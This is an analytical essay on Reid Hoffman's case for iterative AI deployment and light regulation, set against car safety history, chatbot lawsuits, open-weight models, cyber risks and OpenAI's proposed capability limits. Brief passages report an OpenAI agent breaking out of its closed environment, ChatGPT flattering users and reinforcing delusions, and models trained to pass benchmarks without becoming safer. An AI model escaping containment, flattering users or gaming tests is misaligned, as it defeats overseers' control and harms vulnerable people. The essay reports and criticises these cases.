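Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputed this history. He had helped plan the GPT-2 release and co-wrote the 2022 account of the method. He said that GPT-2 had been an early example of iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each stage, and that nobody had based the caution on an expected leap. He thought OpenAI was now setting up a burden of proof that required "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before people could hold anything back.

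### The precautionary principle and "innovation is safety"

Two opposite rules assign that burden. The precautionary principle requires a developer to hold a technology back until someone has shown it to be safe. Permissionless innovation lets people build and release without prior approval and deal with harms as they appear. Hoffman and Beato reject the first and lean heavily towards the second, although they accept some regulation if it follows from experience. They argue that a regulator who has to decide before anyone has used a technology has only theory to go on. Hoffman writes that experts and regulators cannot design the future in detail, because it is "something that society explores and discovers collectively".

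This is a good argument against the strict form of precaution, since nobody could prove a general-purpose tool safe in every use. But there are milder forms, such as the one governments agreed on at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, which says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures to prevent it. Someone could accept this principle and still release most AI products.

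Medicine uses both rules. A company tests a new drug on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then often thousands. A regulator must approve it before general sale, and doctors keep reporting side effects afterwards. Any drug that Hoffman's startup, Manas AI, discovers will have to go through this process. Putting every chatbot update through it would be absurd, but it shows that people can learn in stages and still need permission for the big steps.

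Hoffman and Beato use "innovation is safety" to mean that safety comes from improving a technology, so developers who move quickly also reach the fixes quickly. OpenAI's early experience partly supports this. As part of its research on keeping AI under control, it trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow users' intentions, and developers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original. But in its account of this work, OpenAI also warned that safety and usefulness would not always go together, because more powerful systems often take longer to test and correct, and a company gives up profit while it waits.

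### Benchmarks as a check before law

Hoffman and Beato rely on benchmarks for much of the work of checking AI. Benchmarks are standard public tests that people can run repeatedly on different models. According to the *Superagency* review, Hoffman proposes them as a first step before anyone drafts new laws. Suppose a test measures how often a model gives dangerous medical advice. Developers can compete for the best score, customers can compare the results, and researchers can revise the test in weeks, while a legislature might need years to revise a statute.

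A developer whose model scores badly on a benchmark can still release it, though, or train it to do well on the test without making it much safer. OpenAI also found that existing benchmarks often failed to reflect the risks it saw in practice. For instance, some used multiple-choice questions to judge systems that people use for writing.

This is awkward for the book, because the case for learning from release depends on tests missing things, and if they miss a lot, they are a weak substitute for rules. The two ideas fit together best when developers turn faults found in use into new tests. OpenAI did this in 2026, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Limited use of a new model by its own staff exposed failures that its tests had missed, so the company paused access, built tests from the failures, improved the safeguards and then restored access.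 This is probably the best recent example of the method working, although the public never had access to the model.

### What happened with cars

Hoffman's favourite precedent is the car. He told a conference in December 2023 that society would have no cars, and would be worse off, if people had considered only crashes and injuries (Sternlicht, 2023, *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’*). He also argues that brakes, seat belts and airbags let cars go faster. This is largely true, since nobody would drive at 60 miles an hour in a car that couldn't stop.

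US government figures show how much safer driving became.

| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | about 24 | about 13,000 |
| 1966 | 5.5 | about 51,000 |
| 2024 | about 1.2 | about 39,000 |

When Congress passed the first broad federal law on car safety in 1966, the death rate had already fallen by more than three-quarters, which helps Hoffman's case. But those were hardly years of permissionless innovation, because states licensed drivers and set speed limits, and governments built better roads. The death rate had also been creeping up since 1961.

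After 1966 the rate fell by more than three-quarters again, this time with federal standards in force. The seat belt shows how invention and law worked together. A Volvo engineer designed the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the company let its rivals use the design. Federal rules required belts in new American cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore one. States then began requiring people to wear them, starting with New York in 1984, and now about nine in ten people in front seats do. Carmakers resisted airbags for years before Congress required them.

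So innovation produced the protections, but mandates brought many of them to most drivers, after well over a million Americans had died on the roads. Annual deaths roughly quadrupled between 1921 and 1966, even though deaths per mile fell, because people drove much more. AI could similarly harm more people in total as its use grows, even if each conversation is safer than before.

### Three conditions for learning by release

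Society could learn from cars because crashes were hard to miss, each one killed few people, and manufacturers could change the next model or recall the last. Iterative deployment needs the same conditions:

1. Faults show up in use, clearly enough for someone to trace them to the system.
2. The harm is small enough for society to survive and learn from.
3. The developer can withdraw the release or repair it.

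Most everyday uses of AI meet all three. If a model writes clumsy emails or faulty spreadsheet formulas, users complain, the harm is limited, and the developer fixes it. Harder cases fail to meet them in different ways.

### Chatbots and vulnerable users

Hoffman and Beato have high hopes for AI in mental health, where many people can't find or afford a therapist. A chatbot is cheap and available at any hour, but people in distress are also the users it could harm most.

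On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI. They allege that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage people to harm themselves or others, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states still have to prove these allegations. Florida had sued in June, and the company also faces dozens of private suits. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

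User feedback does not reliably reveal faults of this kind. Someone sinking into a delusion is unlikely to report a chatbot for agreeing with them, and may well give it a high rating. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much. The company acted quickly once staff recognised the problem, but it said it had relied too heavily on users' short-term feedback, which had helped to cause the fault instead of exposing it.

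OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers, so it can fix problems whenever it chooses, but it was slow to strengthen protections for children. In April 2023 it called protecting children a critical focus and said it was looking into ways to verify users' ages. It added parental controls in 2025 and introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections, only in August 2026. OpenAI had identified the risk more than three years before that release, so the need to learn from use can't explain the whole delay.

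Harms like these can kill people even if society as a whole can survive them. Altman told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's agency. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted this and answered that "we refuse to accept that", as Opsahl (2026) reported in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*. Judging the trade fairly requires knowing how many people chatbots have helped through a bad night as well as how many they have hurt, and court cases only reveal the people who were hurt. Hoffman may be right that release does more good than harm overall, but that would not excuse leaving a known fault unfixed.

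He could also say, correctly, that lawsuits are part of how society corrects a technology. The states want court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some of them also want to restrict self-improving AI models unless developers can show that the models are aligned with human values. This precautionary demand came out of experience with a product already on the market.

### Models that nobody can recall

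The third condition is not met when a developer publishes a model's weights. People can keep their copies, retrain them to remove the safeguards and run them where the developer cannot monitor them. Releasing a corrected version does not change the copies people already have. Hoffman suspects that the attackers who heated refrigerators in French supermarkets in October used open-weight models.

Open release lets independent researchers study a model directly and find faults its maker missed. A developer can get some of the benefit of iteration by running the model on its own servers first and publishing the weights later, much as OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. OpenAI also says that developers should consider how a malicious user could modify a model before they share it. But publishing the weights is irreversible, so the precautionary principle suits that decision much better than a rule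 of releasing first and correcting later.

### Dangerous cyber abilities

Anthropic offers its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Access to Mythos started more narrowly in June, when the company gave Claude Mythos 5, an earlier version with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Its public counterpart, Claude Fable 5, passed questions on some topics to a weaker model in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said it would refine the safeguards, which it admitted would block some harmless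 requests.

This is still iterative deployment, but Anthropic chooses who gets access first. That departs from the reasoning in the book, where bloomers want AI in the hands of people with what the *Superagency* review calls "different values and intentions". Such variety helps people find faults in a writing assistant, but when a model can break into computer networks, a user with bad intentions may find a weakness by attacking a hospital.

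Some discoveries are too dangerous for even a limited release. On December 5, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the flaws do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

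Part of this supports Hoffman. The weaknesses had always existed, and two companies found them independently, so others probably will too. It is better for defenders to know first. But defenders know first because the companies tested their models before release and then kept quiet. Releasing the models widely to see what users discovered would have eliminated that lead.

In his "cyber hurricane" remarks two days later, Hoffman responded to such dangers by calling for more computing power for defence and not for a slowdown. He added that one round of repairs would not be enough. People would have to upgrade encryption algorithms regularly as well as the keys, Lichtenberg reported, and the encryption built into chips would be slowest to fix. Giving defenders early access to Mythos is one way to follow this sensible advice. But if hardware takes years to replace, defenders need a longer lead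 over attackers, which a developer can give them by delaying the release of a dangerous ability.

### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

OpenAI itself now proposes more than learning from release. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman write that AI should "maximize human empowerment", which is close to Hoffman's goal. They conclude from this aim that developers should limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people.

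Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is a rough guide to general ability, but two models with the same score could differ greatly in hacking ability.

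Developers could still release and correct their systems between thresholds, but at each threshold the burden of proof would fall on whoever wants to go further. That is much closer to Brundage's view than OpenAI's position was in 2025. The proposal also covers dangers that arise before release. Constantin reported that in September an AI agent at OpenAI broke out of its closed environment and the company suspended work on its strongest models. Customers could not have reported that fault because they didn't have the model.

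The plan does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It also needs rivals to cooperate, and Hoffman doubts they will.

### If AI spreads slowly

The most helpful support for Hoffman's method comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose view of AI is much more modest than his. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI, like electricity or the internet, may transform society, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products and adopting them, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. If they are right, people will have time to notice and correct problems as AI spreads.

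Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient to failures. They think drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Hoffman would agree with most of this, and his call to strengthen cyber defences is meant to build the same kind of resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor are more wary than he is about who gains from AI, since they expect it to bring the same kinds of harm as earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality.

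Their argument is most convincing about harms that grow with adoption, such as biased hiring software or job losses, where a bad product has to spread through many firms before it does the most damage. It is less convincing about cyberattacks, because an attacker can use a new model against hospitals and banks on the day it comes out, even if they may take ten years to reorganise their own work around AI.

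## Which rules for AI Hoffman supports and opposes

Hoffman supports some regulation of AI. Applying the idea of iterative deployment to law, he generally thinks lawmakers should wait until people have used a technology and then deal with the harms they can observe. In October 2025 he said he wanted regulation "in response to what we can actually see" rather than to what people imagine might happen (Aiello, 2025, *Here's How LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman Says AI Needs to Be Regulated*). He hasn't always kept to this approach. He has praised safety rules that came before any evidence of harm, and he has asked for legal protections for developers before anyone knew how often their products went wrong.

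### The White House commitments and Biden's order

In July 2023 Hoffman's company Inflection AI, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House, with no penalties for breaking them. The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to guard unreleased model weights against theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

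President Biden went further that October with an executive order. Developers had to report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used. Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations in January 2025 that the order was "very well developed and handled", according to the CFR transcript. He liked that officials had brought in the leading laboratories, pressed them on the main risks and got them to attack their own models to find faults.

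This praise seems to conflict with a rule against regulating what nobody has seen, since the order's reporting threshold applied to models that didn't exist yet. But the order mostly required large developers to provide information, not to get permission before releasing a model. Hoffman seems to object much less to making developers measure their models than to making them wait to release them.

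### "Law Is Code" and the comparison with robbery

The *Superagency* chapter "Law Is Code" discusses constraints built into technology. Its title reverses a phrase from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued in 1999 that "code is law" because software controls what people can do online much as statutes do elsewhere. For example, a speed limit lets drivers speed and risk a fine, while a limiter built into the car prevents them from speeding. Congress moved in this direction in 2021, when it told regulators to require new cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers and stops or limits the car.

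Built-in constraints are a difficult case for a book about agency. They can save lives, but they can't make exceptions that their designers didn't foresee. Someone driving a dying passenger to hospital can break the speed limit and explain it to a judge afterwards, but not if a limiter prevents the car from speeding. So lawmakers should want better evidence before building a rule into a machine than before passing an ordinary law. Hoffman's preference for learning first makes a lot of sense here.

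The book's more general remarks about regulation are weaker. Hoffman and Beato write that regulation is a way to "compel certainty", but that no regulation can remove all risk. They compare rules for language models with the licensing of doctors and lawyers, and with laws against robbery, which make mugging less likely but don't eliminate it. In its review of *Superagency*, Kirkus objects that these are "vastly different domains" and accuses Hoffman and Beato of hasty generalisations and false dichotomies.

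The reviewer doesn't explain which differences matter, but one that does is that robbery laws mostly punish people after the act, whereas doctors need a medical licence before they can treat anyone. Hoffman and Beato resist this second kind of rule for AI, so the comparison obscures the main disagreement. No law removes all risk, but few people who want AI rules expect one to, and societies keep robbery laws even though muggings still happen.

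The charge that Hoffman relies on false dichotomies also has some merit. He often contrasts rules based on use with rules based on imagination, but a laboratory can test whether a model helps people make a pathogen and so produce evidence before the public has used the model.

### Easing regulation after Biden

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A week later the Associated Press published the interview in which Liedtke asked Hoffman whether he agreed with Trump's Silicon Valley supporters that it was time to ease up on regulating technology. Hoffman answered "I do" and said he hoped for "much more enablement of technology innovation".

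Hoffman praised Biden's AI order that same week, so he probably had other policies in mind. Earlier in the interview he complained that the Biden administration was very negative about cryptocurrency and that some of its staff were somewhat negative about large technology companies. He also told the Council on Foreign Relations that most of the big AI developers would keep up the safety practices in the order anyway, because they were good things to do. That may be true of the companies he knew best, but the order mattered more for a developer that didn't want to follow those practices.

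Hoffman has also asked governments to do more in some areas. In February 2025, he and nine other technology executives and investors called for public data sets and incentives to develop small AI models, according to Kahn (2025), *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter*.

### The argument from national competition

Much of Hoffman's opposition to strict rules comes from his view of competition between countries. The argument runs roughly as follows.

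1. Countries that adopted industrial technology early became great powers, and AI will sort countries in the same way.
2. A country gets good at AI by building and releasing it, which means accepting that some things will go wrong.
3. China will build it whatever the United States does.
4. The countries that lead will set the standards for everyone else.
5. So American rules should not hold American developers back.

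His main evidence for the third premise was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in January 2025 released a model that rivaled OpenAI's best publicly available one, apparently at far lower cost. Hoffman told Goldman that it showed how strong the competition from China was and why America had to stay at the forefront. On the fourth premise, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepSeek's service censors its answers. In a 2025 Wall Street Journal podcast, *Reid Hoffman Says AI Isn’t an ‘Arms Race’*, he rejected the military comparison but still thought America needed to win.

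He applied the same reasoning to Europe. When the host at the Council on Foreign Relations asked about the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, GDPR, Hoffman described a football match between America and China in which the EU wanted to be the referee. He said the referee never wins and isn't very popular either. The only law he then criticised by name was GDPR, which he said in effect amounted to telling Europeans "don't do any of this industry here". That is an exaggeration, since Mistral was founded in Paris in 2023, when GDPR was already in force, and trains large models there. Europe trails America badly in AI, but it also has less venture capital and fewer big technology companies, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to regulation.

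DeepSeek also complicates the argument for going faster. Hoffman believed DeepSeek had needed access to ChatGPT to train its model as it did, and he expected large models to help train many effective smaller ones. If he was right, each American advance also helps China catch up, and a lead gained by moving faster may not last long. Protecting American models from copying might do more to preserve the American lead than lighter safety rules would. Hoffman similarly said that US limits on chip exports slow China down without stopping it and push its engineers to become more efficient.

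Even if the argument is sound, it is a reason to oppose only rules that slow developers down a lot. Having to report test results costs a company with billions of dollars very little. Hoffman's praise for Biden's order suggests he would agree.

### Seat belts and the dispute with David Sacks

In his October 2025 interview with Aiello, Hoffman compared good AI rules to seat belts. He said people "get on the road and then solve it as you go" rather than trying to solve everything first. He had told the Council on Foreign Relations that the car industry resisted seat belts and that the government was right to insist on them, so he accepts that regulators sometimes have to overrule companies.

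Aiello contrasted his view with that of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had written that month that "there will surely be some crisis" and that society should have a system of transparency in place before it comes. The two views are closer than they look, because lawmakers can't respond to what they see unless companies have to disclose information, and that requirement has to exist before the accident.

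David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who had worked with Hoffman at PayPal, responded to Clark's essay by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company or industry it is meant to restrain. Sacks thought Anthropic was exaggerating the dangers of AI to get rules that would hurt startups, and he particularly opposed a patchwork of state laws.

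Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Hoffman then called Anthropic "one of the good guys" on X. He wrote that Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were trying to deploy AI thoughtfully and safely, while some other labs clearly disregarded safety, with bots that "sometimes go full-fascist". He didn't name Elon Musk's xAI as one of those labs, but he left it off his list of responsible developers. Sacks replied that Hoffman was "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Musk endorsed the reply with one word. Hoffman answered that Sacks obviously hadn't read the post, and offered to talk when Sacks was ready for "a professional conversation".

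Neither man answered the other's point. Sacks responded to a claim about AI companies with a complaint about political donations. Hoffman vouched for Anthropic's intentions, but a company can be sincere about safety and still ask for rules that suit it. He also had a financial stake in the argument. He said his firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic, and at the time he sat on Microsoft's board and had money in OpenAI. Google was the only company on his list of responsible developers in which he had no well-known interest.

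Anthropic's support for SB 53 would have been a better defence against the charge that it was trying to crush startups. It was the only major laboratory to back the California law, which requires leading developers to be more open about safety. The law's main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models, so nearly all startups are exempt.

Hoffman's views make regulatory capture more of a worry than his defence of Anthropic suggests. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that people from the industry have to help shape AI regulation because "nobody else actually really understands it", and he thought academics generally didn't grasp the scale of the systems. He is right that a regulator needs to know something about large models to write good rules, but if it depends on the companies for all its knowledge, it can't easily tell when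 they are wrong. Governments can reduce this problem by hiring their own experts and paying them well.

### State laws and safe harbours

In November 2025 Hoffman and his co-host, Aria Finger, discussed new state AI laws in Utah, California and Illinois on his podcast, Possible. The topics ranged from telling users that they are talking to a chatbot to a ban on AI-driven therapy. They also discussed safe harbours, which protect companies from liability if they meet set conditions. The description of Possible's *How we regulate AI could decide the next century* (2025) presents safe harbours as a way to unlock AI's "life-saving potential".

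Hoffman gave details two months later, in Masters of Scale's *AI's new tune, Davos & the need for CEO courage*. He wanted a simple safe harbour for any technology company that offers medical help through AI. The assistant would remind users that it isn't a doctor and tell them to see one if they can. It might also write a summary for the user's doctor. The company would be protected "even when it gets it wrong sometimes". He accepted that someone should work out how many errors are acceptable, but said people could only begin to understand that after deployment.

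The case for this is that fear of lawsuits can keep a useful product from people who have no doctor. An assistant that is right nine times in ten may be much better than nothing, but a claim over the tenth case could ruin its maker. Under ordinary liability rules, the company gets little credit for the people it helped.

But Hoffman wants the law to change before the evidence is available, which he objects to when lawmakers want restrictions. Liability also helps society find out about harm, because an injured patient's lawyer can force a company to hand over its records, and a reminder to see a doctor doesn't replace that. A better safe harbour would expire after a few years and require companies to report serious errors, so that lawmakers had evidence to use when deciding whether to renew it.

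In the same interview, Hoffman said people might need to "lean in more" on protecting children, and blamed xAI for tolerating sexualised images of them. This fits his general rule, since the harm had already happened and everyone could see it.

### The dual mandate

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for slowing development of the most powerful models and asked for independent evaluators to work inside the laboratories. Musk and Altman also supported slowing down. Four days later, in *AI for All Americans*, Hoffman called the proposal "a serious attempt to reconcile technological leadership with safety".

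Hoffman objected that even a workable agreement on pace would not settle how the gains from AI reach ordinary Americans. He argued that companies and governments able to negotiate about safety could also negotiate about this. He proposed that the country adopt a "dual mandate" of prosperity for the many and American leadership in AI, pursuing both while keeping the public safe. He thought decisions over the following 36 months would be crucial.

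In January 2025, Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked Hoffman which institutions would spread AI's benefits. Hoffman replied, in part, that technology made for hundreds of millions of people tends to reach everyone equally, since Apple's chief executive and an Uber driver carry the same iPhone. By September 2026, he expected the market to do less to spread those benefits.

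In the United States, "dual mandate" usually refers to the Federal Reserve's duty to pursue both stable prices and maximum employment. Those goals sometimes conflict, and Hoffman's will too. For example, a tax on AI companies could pay for retraining but might shrink the American lead. The essay's general statement of the mandate doesn't specify which goal a government should put first when they conflict.

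He was more specific in a Washington Post interview published around the same time. A Russian news agency's summary, ПРАЙМ's *Сооснователь LinkedIn призвал власти сосредоточиться на пользе ИИ* (2026), reports that he suggested free AI assistants to help Americans with health, education and legal questions. He wanted people to have the benefits as soon as they appear, not a generation later. Free assistants would help many people who can't pay for advice, though if the government bought them from OpenAI or Anthropic, Hoffman would profit as an investor.

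### Data-centre deals

The essay's main worked example is data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. They had become very unpopular by then. In August, Semafor's *US tech leaders stage data center charm offensive* (2026) reported that New York had banned their construction and that local bans nationwide had increased since late June, when there were 300. Meta had just announced a $1 billion fund for communities that host data centres.

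Hoffman thinks the people who will live beside a data centre should decide whether it gets built and on what terms. He wants local governments to negotiate in public and use as much leverage as they can. If a company wants a thirty-year tax break and a secrecy agreement and leaves residents to pay for new power lines, he says, "that's a deal people are right to reject". According to ПРАЙМ, he wants companies legally bound to provide benefits such as lower electricity bills, guaranteed jobs, money for roads, and protection from noise and pollution.

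Hoffman opposes towns refusing to negotiate over data centres, because they lose the jobs and tax revenue while the computers go elsewhere, perhaps abroad. The political scientist Kreps (2026), in *Communities Should Capture the Benefits of AI Data Centers*, similarly urges officials to seek better terms before they reject a project. Hoffman had been harsher in January, when he called Senator Bernie Sanders's position on data centres "stupid" and said it would send the economic benefits to Canada.

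Liu (2026), in *“Local control” of data centers is a Big Tech con*, objects that underfunded local governments are no match for developers. Hoffman's argument supports this. If a company can easily build elsewhere, a small town has little leverage, and towns that want the tax revenue may undercut each other. States could help by setting minimum terms for all developers and paying for lawyers and engineers to advise the towns.

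### What he said about electricity prices

Hoffman changed his mind about data centres and electricity bills during 2026. In January he said critics hadn't "even yet made the case" that AI was raising prices, though he allowed it could. In April he went further, saying that rising electricity costs had "no correlation with the data centers", according to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman says AI is going to be blamed* (2026). In the September essay he wrote that costs were up 20 percent because of data centres in places like New Jersey, and he criticised accelerationists for claiming that data centres had nothing to do with the increase. He didn't mention that he had made nearly the same claim in April.

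Some evidence supported his April position. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found in 2025 that states where demand for power grew had tended to have smaller price rises in recent years, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. But that finding was an average over years when most places had spare power. Supply had become tight on New Jersey's regional grid, which covers all or part of 13 states. Electricity bills in New Jersey rose by 17 to 20 percent in June 2025, after an auction in which power plants sold commitments to be available. The grid's independent monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the auction's $14.7 billion cost to existing and expected data centres.

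So the evidence about New Jersey was public well before April 2026. Hoffman deserves credit for accepting it, but someone who asks lawmakers to follow the evidence should say when he has misjudged it. The episode also suggests that people who invest in an industry may be slow to accept evidence against it, even when the harm appears on monthly bills.

The local deals Hoffman favours also don't protect people in other states. Because the auction covers the whole region, a data centre in Virginia can raise bills in Newark, New Jersey, even if its county negotiates excellent terms for its own residents. People in New Jersey have no say in those terms. Hoffman said in January that developers should add at least as much power as they use. That would help New Jersey households far more, but a state or federal regulator would probably have to require it.

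### When there is enough evidence

A rule of regulating only after the evidence arrives needs to specify how much evidence is enough, or companies can always ask for another year of data. Hoffman's best answer is in his Council on Foreign Relations talk, where he used the example of terrorist videos on social media. He would have the government define the harm, make companies measure it and have auditors check the figures. Penalties would rise with the number of viewers, so a company might pay very little if one person saw a video, more at 10,000 viewers and more again at 100,000. He opposed telling companies how to stop the videos, for instance with a compulsory fifteen-minute delay on posts.

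This design is good because it settles in advance what evidence leads to what consequence, which avoids later arguments about whether there is enough evidence. It also lets the companies, which know their own systems best, find the cheapest fix. Hoffman suggested similar audits for AI developers, with results open to government inquiry if not to the public.

It works for harms that people can measure and companies can pay for. Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and the company could pay at most $50 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the expected penalty is only $500 million. A company that cared only about money would turn down a $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk, although society would gain a net $4 billion from it on average.

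Hoffman treats the worst dangers differently and supports guarding against them before they cause harm. When the host asked what he would do in charge of AI regulation, he began with rogue states, terrorists and criminals who might take down the power grid, and said the country should make sure it was protected against them. He also told an audience member that the law should forbid some things outright where there was "really bad harm at scale".

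That is sensible, but it means he accepts precaution for some dangers, so the argument is about which ones. Amodei would include the risks from the most powerful models, and Hoffman has applauded his proposal. Hoffman hasn't said what test result would persuade him that a particular model called for precaution. The independent evaluators in Amodei's plan could help, because they would see a model's dangerous abilities before its first user did.
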